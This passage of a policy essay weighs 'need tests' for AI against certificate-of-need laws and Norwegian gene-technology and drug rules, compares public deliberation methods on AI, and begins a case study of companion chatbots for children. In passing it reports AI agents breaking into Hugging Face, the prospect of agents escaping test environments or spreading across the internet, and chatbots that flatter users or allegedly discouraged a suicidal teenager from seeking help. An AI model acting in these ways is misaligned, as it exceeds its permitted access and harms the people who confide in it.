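The laws don't seem to have controlled costs. Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan found in 1998 that long-established programmes were associated with about 5 per cent lower spending on acute care, but with no significant reduction in total health spending. Costs did not surge in states that repealed their laws. The laws may also have reduced access to care. Thomas Stratmann and Christopher Koopman estimated in 2016 that states with these laws had 30 per cent fewer hospitals per person, including in rural areas. States differ in many other ways, so the laws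 may not have caused the whole gap.

The best argument for certificate-of-need laws was that surgeons who operate more often get better results. In 2002 Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues reported on more than 900,000 older Americans who had heart bypass surgery. Death rates were 5.1 per cent in states without the laws and 4.4 per cent in states that had kept them throughout, and hospitals in those states did far more of the operations. But when Vivian Ho and colleagues followed states that dropped the laws, deaths after bypass surgery fell relative to states that kept them, at least for a while. The second study is more convincing because it tracks what happened when the law changed.

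In most of these states, existing hospitals can formally oppose a newcomer's application, which gives them a way to delay or block a competitor.

### Genetically modified crops

Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Gene Technology Act* (1993) allows the release of a genetically modified organism only if it poses no risk to health or the environment. Officials must also give "considerable weight" to whether the release would benefit society and promote sustainable development. The Norwegian government turned this into a checklist, which includes these questions:

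- Is there a demand or a need for the product?
- Will it help to solve a social problem?
- Is it significantly better than similar products already on the market?
- Are there more suitable ways to solve the problem?

These questions are close to the ones about purpose and alternatives that someone who claims society needs an AI system has to answer. In Norway, an advisory board of scientists, ethicists and representatives of interested groups considers them. Roger reports in *In the Public Interest?* that until about 2015 the board had never judged that society needed a genetically modified organism. Sometimes it had good reason, as when a crop resisted a pest that Norway doesn't have. But a test that every product fails doesn't help officials choose between products. Because modified carnations posed no risk, officials allowed imports of eleven kinds that the board considered useless.

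The Norwegian Public Committee on Gene Technology, an expert body, reviewed the Act in *Gene technology in a sustainable future* (2023). All eleven members wanted to keep some assessment of benefit to society, sustainability and ethics, but seven thought the current rules put too many obstacles in the way of useful products. The whole committee wanted to exempt field trials from the assessment, since researchers need trials to find out whether a product is useful.

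The EU approves genetically modified crops on safety alone, but since 2015 a directive has let member states keep an approved crop from being grown on their land. A government can ask the company to leave its country out of the authorisation. If the company refuses, the government can ban cultivation for reasons such as farming policy or socio-economic effects, as long as those reasons don't contradict the EU's safety assessment.

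In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU (2026) upheld Italy's ban on growing MON 810, a genetically modified maize. An Italian farmer had challenged the ban after being fined €50,000 and ordered to destroy his crop. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU court legitimises Italia ban on cultivation of GM maize*, a state need not justify such a ban if the company doesn't object. The directive therefore lets a country refuse a crop without requiring anyone to show whether it is needed. Roger adds that a country that bans growing a crop must still let the seeds, food and feed circulate.

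### Safe enough, or worth having

Another modified maize, line 1507, shows that a product can be safe enough and still not worth having. It makes its own insecticide and tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate. The company wanted to sell it in Norway for animal feed and industrial processing. Scientific advisers found it essentially identical to ordinary maize apart from the added traits, and in 2016 the Environment Agency recommended allowing it.

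The Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment (2017) agreed that these uses posed no increased risk but still banned the maize. It pointed out that Norway had withdrawn glufosinate from sale at home because it was dangerous, and that many Norwegians thought it wrong to import a crop that exposed people elsewhere to the same chemical. It added that the maize had no traits useful to Norwegians and that it knew of nobody in Norway who wanted to buy it.

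| | Risk test | Need test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is it safe enough? | Is it worth having at all? |
| Compared with | An acceptable level of harm | Other ways to solve the problem, including doing nothing |
| How a company can pass | Make the product safer | Show that people would be worse off without it |
| Maize line 1507 | Passed | Failed |

The Ministry considered the ethical objection sufficient by itself, so lack of need was only a supporting reason for the ban. The rejected cephalosporins are a clearer example of a need test, because some had proved safe and effective and officials turned them down only because other drugs would do. The maize ban also caused very little loss, because nobody wanted the product. A need test is much harder to apply when millions of people want something that the authorities consider unnecessary.

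### What the law requires of AI

#### The EU AI Act

The main European law on AI, the EU AI Act, deals mostly with risk. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to manage the software's risks, document how it works and let humans oversee it, but doesn't have to show that it helps employers choose better people. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, criticises the Act for lacking any way to assess benefits to society alongside risks.

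The Act does ban some uses outright, and these bans have applied since February 2025. They cover:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- predicting that somebody will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality
- scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
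- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring traits such as race or religion from people's bodies or faces
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

The last item contains something like a need test. Police may use live facial recognition only when it is strictly necessary for one of a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally only with permission from a judge or an independent authority. So Fourie's criticism is right about most of the Act but not this part. The Act doesn't bind British police, who can scan crowds under much looser conditions.

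In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027 or later, but left the bans unchanged. During the negotiations in 2026, both the European Parliament and national governments backed another ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

#### Necessity in data protection

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains a more general test. Before an organisation uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, it must assess in writing whether the use is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. A use is necessary if nothing less intrusive would achieve the purpose, and proportionate if the benefit justifies the intrusion.

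In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the school board in the northern town of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) after a school used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils for a few weeks. The school had hoped to save teachers' time, and the parents had consented. The authority objected partly because the school could have taken attendance without cameras, and its decision didn't depend on whether the software made mistakes.

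However, the organisation that wants the system writes the assessment and chooses the purpose. A company that wants to predict which customers will leave has to explain why it needs their data to do that, but not why anyone else needs the prediction. The test also doesn't apply to systems that handle no personal data.

#### Treaties, cities and Illinois

Some international texts come closer to asking whether a system should exist. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires each member to assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can still decide against a ban, and the duty does not cover systems that are merely useless.

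UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI is broader, but nobody can enforce it. It calls for organisations to justify using AI at all by showing that the method is appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim and rests on sound science. In *Reimagining AI for Environmental Justice and Creativity*, a collection edited by Reia, Forelle and Wang (2025), Jess Reia goes further and proposes "AI minimisation", mainly for environmental reasons. This would include a strict assessment of whether each system is needed, though the essay doesn't explain who would assess the systems or how.

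Cities and states have mostly skipped the assessment and written their conclusions into law. When San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, its supervisors declared that the technology's danger to civil liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". They included no procedure for reviewing that judgement if the benefits grow.

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the patient's consent, to record and analyse sessions, but AI may not conduct therapy or make treatment decisions on its own. Legislators had good reason to worry about unqualified chatbots. But the law gives companies no way to win approval by proving in a trial that their system helps people, as drug companies can.

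### Objections to a need test

**It would protect companies already on the market.** The certificate-of-need laws are the best evidence for this objection. Norway had the same problem, since regulators could judge a new drug unnecessary once a few similar brands were approved. It partly solved this by treating a cheaper version of an approved drug as needed. The danger would be greater with AI. If a regulator compared every new writing assistant with ChatGPT and required a significant improvement, hardly any start-up would pass. The regulator should therefore decide whether a class of systems is needed, such as AI writing assistants for schools, and let any company that meets the conditions sell one.

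Officials applying Norway's need clause only had to compare a finished drug with the drugs already available, not foresee what people would need. Several evaluations found that the clause caused no significant delay for important drugs. Officials also kept out at least two drugs, benoxaprofen and ticrynafen, that other countries approved and later withdrew because of their side effects. But Norway was a small market that relied on companies developing drugs for everyone else. If every large country had applied the same clause, companies might have stopped working on some drugs that turned out to matter, and Norway's experience can't show how many.

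AI also changes much faster than medicine. The payment a typical American user would require to give up chatbots rose about twentyfold between December 2024 and March 2026. A committee that ruled on the need for chatbots at the start of that period would have had to reconsider by the end, so five-year approvals would be far too long.

Trade law can block a need test, but it does not always do so. The European agreement that ended Norway's need clause left the Gene Technology Act in place, because Norway had reserved the right to consider matters other than health and the environment. To defend the maize ban, the Ministry relied on a World Trade Organization case about seal products, in which the judges accepted that a country may restrict imports to protect public morals. This was the Ministry's own legal opinion, but it suggests that a test is more likely to survive a trade challenge if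 the government applies it equally to domestic and foreign products and gives its reasons openly.

The EU's AI Act is a bigger obstacle for member states. It generally prevents them from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, except where it allows them to, as with police facial recognition. If France or Poland wanted to require proof that an AI product is needed, EU law would probably have to change, perhaps to let countries opt out as they can for genetically modified crops. A government can more easily apply such a test to the systems it buys for its own use.

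Asking whether a product is needed can cause long delays, but it doesn't have to. Norway began consulting on maize 1507 in 2003 and banned it in 2017. On the same day, the Ministry banned three kinds of modified oilseed rape that had been awaiting a decision since 1997. At that pace, the public would have moved on to something else before a committee finished considering an AI system. Medicines officials, however, used the same question to save time, because they could reject an unneeded drug without studying it in detail.

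Delay also favours one side, and the default determines which. Under the Gene Technology Act, Norway allows a crop approved elsewhere in the single market unless it bans the crop, so delay helps the seller. Under the need clause, a company couldn't sell a drug until officials approved it, so delay helped companies whose drugs were already on the market.

### What a need test for AI would have to contain

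A test that avoided most of these problems would need the following:

1. **A narrow scope.** It would apply only where somebody already decides on others' behalf, as with publicly funded systems, products for children and street cameras.
2. **A written question.** The law would require officials to say who needs the class of systems, for what purpose, and compared with which alternatives, including ones without AI. A lower price would count as an advantage.
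3. **Independent judges.** Neither the sponsor nor its competitors would decide. Competitors could submit evidence but couldn't veto an application.
4. **Published reasons and a right of appeal.** Norway's officials gave up both to gain flexibility, and few people outside defended their system when it was in danger.
5. **Room for trials and exceptions.** A company could test a system on a limited number of willing people, and a professional could apply to use a refused one for a particular person. A large number of such requests would be a sign that the refusal was wrong.
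6. **A deadline with a known default.** If officials missed it, for instance, the company could run a limited trial but not a full launch.
7. **An early expiry date.** Both approvals and refusals would lapse after a year or two unless officials renewed them on new evidence.

These features conflict to some extent. Appeals and published reasons take time, and a small agency might struggle to review its decisions every year. That is a reason to keep the scope narrow. The test also could not apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose to judge.

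AI therapy shows how such a test would differ from the Illinois law. A chatbot may well be worse than a good therapist whom a patient could see next week, but for a patient facing six months on a waiting list, the realistic alternatives might be a self-help book, a telephone helpline or nothing. Officials could refuse the system as a replacement for therapists but allow a supervised trial for people on the waiting list, with a date for deciding whether it had helped them. They would still have little control over patients who confide in a general chatbot, which the Illinois law probably doesn't cover either if the company never sells it as therapy.

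## How the public can take part in the decision

Under a need test, a few officials still judge what millions of people would be worse off without. Norway's drug regulators worked that way, and hardly anyone else defended their system when it was under threat. A government could instead poll the public, hold a vote, or pay a small group of citizens to study the question for several weekends. These methods differ mainly in how much people learn before they answer and whether anyone has to act on the answer.

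### Six ways to decide about a technology

In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to get its own advice on new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, approved the studies. Staff consulted outside experts and interested groups, often spent a year or more on a study, and set out options without recommending any. In 1983 the office reported that there was little scientific evidence for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Expert advice can therefore help a legislature restrict the use of a technology. But ordinary people had almost no part in the work, and the office depended on the support of the politicians it advised. A new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995, and some critics complained that its reports arrived too late.

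According to Mail.ru's *Эксперты ООН видят угрозу в сосредоточении разработок ИИ в нескольких странах*, a United Nations panel of 40 AI specialists warned in its first report that governments are falling behind the technology and that its concentration in a few countries and companies threatens democracy.

In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body, began holding consensus conferences. About fifteen volunteers with no special knowledge prepared over two weekends, chose their questions, put them to experts in public over several days, and wrote a joint report. After the first conference, on gene technology, the Danish parliament left genetically modified animals out of a public research programme, although the report did not bind it.

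Organisers of a citizens' assembly send out invitations at random and then draw members by lot, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. The members hear evidence over weeks or months and vote on recommendations. DemocracyNext, which supports such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum the next year.

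A deliberative poll measures individual opinions instead of producing a joint text. Colorado Politics (2026) traces the method to the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, who ran the first one in Britain in 1994. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in small groups, question experts, and answer the questionnaire again.

In a referendum everyone can vote, but only on one proposal. In November 2005, 56 per cent of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament kept extending the ban, and it was still in force twenty years later. A public decision to hold back a technology can therefore last, though the Swiss ban also supports Bostrom's worry that a temporary stop will become permanent.

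Most decisions still go through ordinary legislation. In Britain, a parliamentary committee on human rights called in 2026 for an AI law and a dedicated regulator, and a member of parliament introduced a separate bill on superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Bills that individual members introduce without government support rarely become law.

| Method | Who takes part | What they learn | What they may decide | Who must answer |
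|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert assessment | Specialists, with advice from interested groups | A great deal, often over a year or more | Which options to describe | Nobody |
| Consensus conference | About 15 volunteers | Answers to their own questions | What to recommend | Nobody, though parliament may listen |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 50 to 200 people drawn by lot | Evidence from invited speakers | What to recommend | The body that convened it, if it promised to |
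| Deliberative poll | Usually a few hundred people from a random sample | Briefing papers and experts' answers | Only their own opinions | The sponsor, if it promised to |
| Referendum | Everyone who votes | Whatever they pick up from the campaign | Yes or no to one proposal | The government, if the vote is binding |
| Ordinary legislation | Elected members | Hearings, staff research and lobbying | Almost any law | Members, at the next election |

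### What citizens' panels on AI concluded

#### Belgium, 2024

Belgium held an early panel on AI during its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments meet. Wetherall-Grujić (2024), in *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI*, reports that organisers invited 16,200 people and chose 60 of the just over 1,000 who were interested. The panel met for three weekends between February and April 2024, saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, questioned experts, and agreed on nine messages. For example, they wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and humans to stay involved in decisions.

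Their opinions changed a great deal. Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Its development worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| It is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| It has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |

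There was no comparison group, so the figures can't separate the effect of the discussions from the effects of the news or of using AI more that spring. They also don't show whether the new opinions were more accurate. The panel's text cites a forecast that 7 per cent of jobs would disappear. If that forecast was too low, participants may have become calmer about jobs because they had poor information.

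Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the panel's sessions and describe them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The organisers asked only how Europe should develop AI, not whether it should. The speakers included no trade unions or digital rights groups. When organisers thought participants were becoming too critical, they changed the experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel mainly lent public support to policies that large technology companies already favoured.

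The evidence about the choice of speakers is damaging, but the conclusion is too strong. The 60 citizens also wrote that AI monopolies were not sustainable, and they suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining, which technology companies had not been lobbying for.

It is hard to find anything an authority did as a result of the panel. EU negotiators had settled the AI Act two months before it first met. The organisers hoped to influence the EU's priorities for the following five years, and an official promised to pass on the panel's messages. But Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel, describes the messages in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* as a general direction rather than specific measures, so a minister could agree with nearly all of them without changing anything.

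#### Switzerland, 2025

The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection in unusual detail. Organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to take part for four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted draw.

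Volunteers differed somewhat from the people who only answered the questionnaire. Forty-nine per cent had a higher education, compared with 44 per cent of all respondents, and 7 per cent placed themselves clearly on the political right, compared with 11 per cent. The draw corrected the imbalance in education and slightly reduced the political one. It couldn't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how much people cared about AI.

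The assembly's 40 members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit AI. They also wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", that an "all-AI" world didn't appeal to them, and that everyone should be free not to use it. Yet on average they said they had become more favourable to AI by the end. The assembly had no official mandate, so the government didn't have to respond.

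#### Germany and the EU

North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, held its first statewide citizens' assembly from April to June 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026) reports that members proposed an AI chatbot to answer all questions about long-term care and let people apply for help. They presented their recommendations to the president of the state parliament. This is a rare case of citizens asking for a particular kind of AI system. But the organisers had asked them how digital progress and AI could support people in old age, which assumed that AI was part of the answer. If the organisers had asked what old people most need, the members might have chosen more carers, or a telephone line staffed by people.

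Members of another German assembly, which discussed AI in a district's administration, were freer to object. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, they accepted AI in principle but wanted the district to introduce it in phases under binding rules. They also opposed letting AI alone decide about people's rights or benefits.

The largest of these panels had about 150 members, randomly selected from all 27 EU countries. Over three months, they drew up 23 recommendations to the European Commission on strengthening democracy, with AI among the topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission said the recommendations would "inform its work", which commits it to very little.

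### What deliberative polls on AI found

Companies have paid for some of the largest exercises. Meta ran an early one on chatbots with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Navigating the Future of AI* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) describes this exercise, which had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. People who had never used a chatbot were much less willing than users to let one be offensive. According to the report, such gaps generally narrowed because both groups moved towards each other.

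In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part as partners, and academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing papers for balance. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to medical and financial uses when the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before acting.

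The result can help a company design an agent, but a government can't determine from it whether agents should exist. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the findings and calls consultation an important step, without promising to change any product. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of work the company was already doing.

The lab also ran a poll closer to lawmaking, asking Americans in October 2025 about proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which regulates software that helps decide things like who gets a job or a home. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 who didn't deliberate. The control groups make this a better design than Belgium's. If support for a rule rose by ten points among participants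 and by four in the control group, researchers could credit about six points to the deliberation. But Colorado's legislature had already postponed the act that summer, and it didn't have to wait for the poll or follow its results.

### Why a poll and a deliberated judgment can differ

In October 2026 the polling organisation AP-NORC found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Rose (2026) notes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly 8 in 10 Americans consider government regulation of AI urgent, but that they hardly agree on how to regulate it or whom to trust with regulating it.

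Politicians should take these answers seriously, since the people who gave them can vote. But people who say "too fast" may want different policies. One may worry about a daughter who can't find a first job and want money for retraining. Another may worry about fake videos and want a labelling law. Perhaps only a third, who worries about human extinction, wants a pause. A poll also doesn't make anyone weigh the trade-offs. Somebody who says "too fast" may answer differently after hearing that a slowdown could delay a cure, or that a rival country might carry on. Hearing how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face could strengthen their view.

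Public deliberations so far have mostly made participants more positive about AI. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier research on deliberative polls found this too. These results don't show that fear of AI is just ignorance. The Belgian participants spent their first day watching demonstrations of what AI can do, and a panel that spent that day on the incidents of 2026 might well have become more worried.

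Averages can also hide how individual views changed. The average can rise because everyone became slightly keener, or because some people changed sides while others moved the opposite way. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* that researchers should measure whether a deliberation reshuffles who agrees with whom, because otherwise they can't distinguish these two cases. The Belgian averages don't show which one occurred.

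Even a perfectly random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a vote of 24 to 16 in an assembly can't show what most of the country would think. An assembly is better at producing reasons and workable compromises than at measuring opinion.

None of these exercises seems to have asked participants whether companies should pause frontier training or governments should ban superintelligence. The polls show that many people are uneasy about the pace of AI development, but there is therefore little evidence of what they would choose after studying the options.

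### Fourie's framework for deciding on a system

Fourie, the critic of the EU AI Act's focus on risk, proposes a procedure for judging one AI system at a time. It has three stages:

1. **Setting the rules.** Policymakers, with representatives of the people affected, independent experts and the system's developers, fix the scope, the deadline, the standards of evidence, and what happens if nobody agrees. They also choose who takes part and appoint facilitators.
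2. **Judging the system.** A wider group discusses how the system would affect people's freedom. This includes interpreters, who explain technical points and help those affected to put their views.
3. **Deciding.** Facilitators check that the discussion followed the rules. The decision-makers then apply the agreed method, such as consensus or a majority vote, and publish their decision with the reasons and any remaining disagreements.

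Freedom here means both what people are able to do, such as read or stay healthy ("freedom as capability"), and the options that the world around them offers, such as jobs and fair institutions ("freedom as opportunity"). Participants take topics from the United Nations' development goals and judge whether the system clearly enables people, clearly constrains them, or has mixed effects. They record their arguments in a log and don't add up a score.

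The German care chatbot, for example, could clearly increase the capability of a woman who looks after her husband and can only deal with forms at midnight. Its effect on opportunity could be mixed. More people would get the help they are entitled to, but the office might close its counter and leave people who can't use a chatbot with nowhere to get help. The decision-makers could approve the chatbot on condition that the counter stays open. Fourie's list of possible responses runs from public information and voluntary standards to subsidies, binding laws and state-run systems.

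The framework has a clear advantage over the Belgian panel because somebody has to make a decision and publish the reasons for it. But the same kinds of people set the rules and make the decision, so developers help decide about their own product. Affected people join by answering an open invitation, which favours those with time and strong opinions. Choosing them by lot would reduce that problem. The procedure has no separate step for asking whether something simpler would do, although an organiser could easily add the questions about need. The framework is still a proposal, and Fourie expects the process to take a lot of time.

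### Data centres, where the public has real power

Local people have had more influence over data centres than over AI itself. In April 2026 voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a developer was building a huge data centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle, decided that the city must ask them before giving large tax advantages to future projects. The same month Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on new large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Data centres need land, electricity and often water, and local officials, who are easy to vote out, can refuse some of these.

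This power covers noise, water, electricity bills and tax breaks, but not what the computers do. A council can't tell whether a building will help to train a frontier model or store hospital records, and the owner can change its use without altering the building. Residents who refuse a data centre because they fear superintelligence may therefore block something harmless. Residents also get no say in whether a data centre they accept runs a maths tutor or a system that ranks job applicants.

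A refusal may also just move the project. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a data centre complex called Project Blue, and the developer kept pursuing it outside the city limits. If enough local governments refused data centres, they could slow the growth of compute and so the pace of AI. But the slowdown would be a side effect, with nobody checking whether safety researchers were using the time, and construction would move to places where residents have less power to object.

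Residents could bargain over new data centres in their area. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents recommendations from a one-day assembly in Edinburgh in spring 2026, where 99 participants discussed AI policy. The recommendations include community benefit trusts, which would give local people a share of the gains from the centres but still leave the choice of AI systems to the companies.

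### Objections to asking the public

#### Organisers can steer the result

Whoever chooses the question and the speakers has a lot of influence, as the Belgian panel shows. Its oversight committee met four times and didn't prevent the problem. It is less clear whether the organisers swayed the Swiss assembly. EPFL's AI centre organised it, one of its professors gave the main introduction, and one of the final proposals was lasting public funding for AI research at places such as EPFL. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who had heard a one-sided selection of evidence might not know it. The members may have wanted the funding anyway, since 57 per cent of people in the earlier survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10 per cent for technology companies.

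Organisers can reduce their influence over a panel by letting its members decide what to ask, as the Danish volunteers did, and by letting critics and supporters of a system each choose half the speakers. The most important safeguard is to include "don't build it" among the options, because otherwise the panel can only help design a system that somebody else has already chosen.

#### People know too little

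More than half of the people in the Swiss survey said they weren't familiar with AI, but people can learn about a subject by deliberating on it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite studies in which participants in deliberative forums gained factual knowledge and adopted more moderate, considered views. This learning depends on good teaching. Petit and Oleart also observed an EU panel on virtual worlds where organisers paired the experts' answers with jokes from an improvisational theatre troupe, and a participant was still asking what the metaverse was during the last session.

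Some questions don't suit a citizens' assembly, however well its members are taught. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks that citizens are well placed to say how much risk a society should accept and to review whether institutions acted properly, but not to diagnose a technical incident. That seems right. Forty people can't work out in four days how likely an AI agent is to escape its test environment, but they can decide whether a 1 per cent chance of a given harm is worth a given benefit, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

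#### Deliberation is too slow

Enríquez and colleagues agree that deliberation is slow because people need time to understand each other and change their minds. But the meetings themselves can be short. The Swiss assembly finished within 16 days of its first session, and the Belgian panel within 58. Both would fit inside even the shorter of Amodei's proposed waiting periods. Recruiting members and preparing evidence take longer, but a government could do both in advance by keeping a pool of citizens already drawn by lot and taught the basics.

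No assembly could meet during an emergency, such as a swarm of AI agents spreading across the internet. Xiyue suggests that citizens could set limits beforehand on what officials may do, so that officials could act at once within them. A citizens' group could also judge afterwards whether the officials had kept to the limits.

AI could speed up parts of the work. Enríquez and colleagues propose using it to summarise thousands of contributions, prompt people to reflect, and keep discussions civil, but they warn that AI summaries often under-represent minority views. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such tools well. Using an AI company's model to summarise what the public thinks of AI companies would also create a conflict of interest.

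#### Governments ignore the recommendations

Governments often fail to follow through on what citizens' assemblies propose. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The convention's members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The Belgian citizens seem to have expected something similar, because they made follow-up one of their four main requests.

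Making an assembly's recommendations binding would create a different problem, because voters don't elect its members and can't remove them. Petit and Oleart cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who objects that giving power to a few people chosen by lot requires everyone else to defer to them blindly. A reasonable middle course is to require the government to accept or reject each recommendation by a set date and give its reasons in parliament, where the opposition could challenge them. For a decision as large as a ban on superintelligence, a legislature could follow Ireland's example and put the assembly's proposal to a referendum, so that all voters could make the final decision.

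#### People in other countries have no voice

Frontier models could harm or help people everywhere, but most of the companies that build them are American or Chinese. Even a perfect citizens' assembly in Ohio would leave out almost everyone affected. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) calls the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. Governments spoke there, but many of them don't let their citizens speak freely.

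In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes that the public take part directly, in three steps. First, AI companies would use their chatbots, which reach about a billion people each, to ask users what they want from AI and what it should never do. People in different countries would then revise the results in online discussions. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly, which could replace everything decided before. If AI advanced too quickly for the later steps, the world would at least have the results of the first.

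Large consultations are feasible. According to Landemore, Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025, and Meta held discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries on harassment in virtual reality. But chatbot users aren't a representative sample of humanity, and Landemore accepts that the first step would have limited legitimacy. The companies would also be collecting opinions about their own conduct, and their record is poor. In 2023 Anthropic tested a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. But Landemore points out that a small internal team, with advice from some outsiders, wrote the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2026.

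The global result wouldn't bind anyone. Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, but that may be too slow if superintelligence arrives in a few years. It might help sooner with distrust between rivals. If citizens in America and China studied the same evidence separately and both groups wanted their governments to stop at the same point, each government would find it harder to claim that only the other side's public wanted a slowdown.

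## A worked case: companion chatbots for children

Suppose a state government asks 40 citizens, drawn by lot, whether companies may sell companion chatbots to children. It gives them four weekends, lets critics and supporters of the products each choose half the speakers, and convenes a separate group of teenagers to tell the adults what the apps are like to use. The citizens are free to answer "don't sell them". They first have to agree on which products they are judging.

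### Which chatbots are in question

The class is chatbots, such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, that are designed for an ongoing personal relationship and used by people under 18. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 1119* (2026), users can shape a persona's looks and character and treat it as a friend, mentor, therapist or lover. A program that teaches fractions falls outside the class, however friendly its tone, and so does a device that speaks for a child who can't. One rough test is what the child would lose if the program forgot them. A tutoring program would have to find out again which fractions the child gets wrong, but a child using a companion would lose much of the relationship.

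General-purpose chatbots are the hard case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, confided in ChatGPT before he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking his family's help. The committee considers ChatGPT and Gemini capable of being companions too, since many such systems recall earlier chats, use emotional language and flatter the user.

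Legislators have defined companion chatbots in two ways. California's definition covers any system "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions such as customer service. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, covers chatbots designed to simulate friendship, companionship or therapy, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). California's definition includes almost every good chatbot, while a company might avoid the GUARD Act's by calling its product an assistant. The panel could judge only products designed as companions, but apply any rule about a dangerous feature to every chatbot that children use.

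### Who is supposed to need one

Supporters claim that some children need companion chatbots, meaning that these children would be seriously worse off without one, given their alternatives. They say lonely children need company, shy children need practice in conversation, and troubled children need someone to talk to at night.

The first claim can't be true of most teenagers. Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries in 2026, and in the median country 93 per cent had at least one friend they saw mainly in person. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that fewer than one in 20 had no close friend, online or off. Among those without a trusted adult outside the family, the share was one in ten.

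People with friends can still have nobody to confide in. Feeling like a burden to others led young people to risky use of AI more than isolation did, according to a Rithm Project study reported by KEYT. A 24-year-old man went back to AI because he felt that people "got tired of me complaining". The best argument that some people need a chatbot is probably that it doesn't get tired of their complaints.

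The claim about practice is weaker. The committee cites a 2026 study in *Science* that found AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than human answers did. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were less willing to repair a quarrel. A teenager who practises on a partner that always agrees won't learn much about disagreement. A company could build a chatbot that argues back, but the same study found that people trusted flattering chatbots more and wanted to keep using them.

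### What researchers have found

#### Surveys of young people

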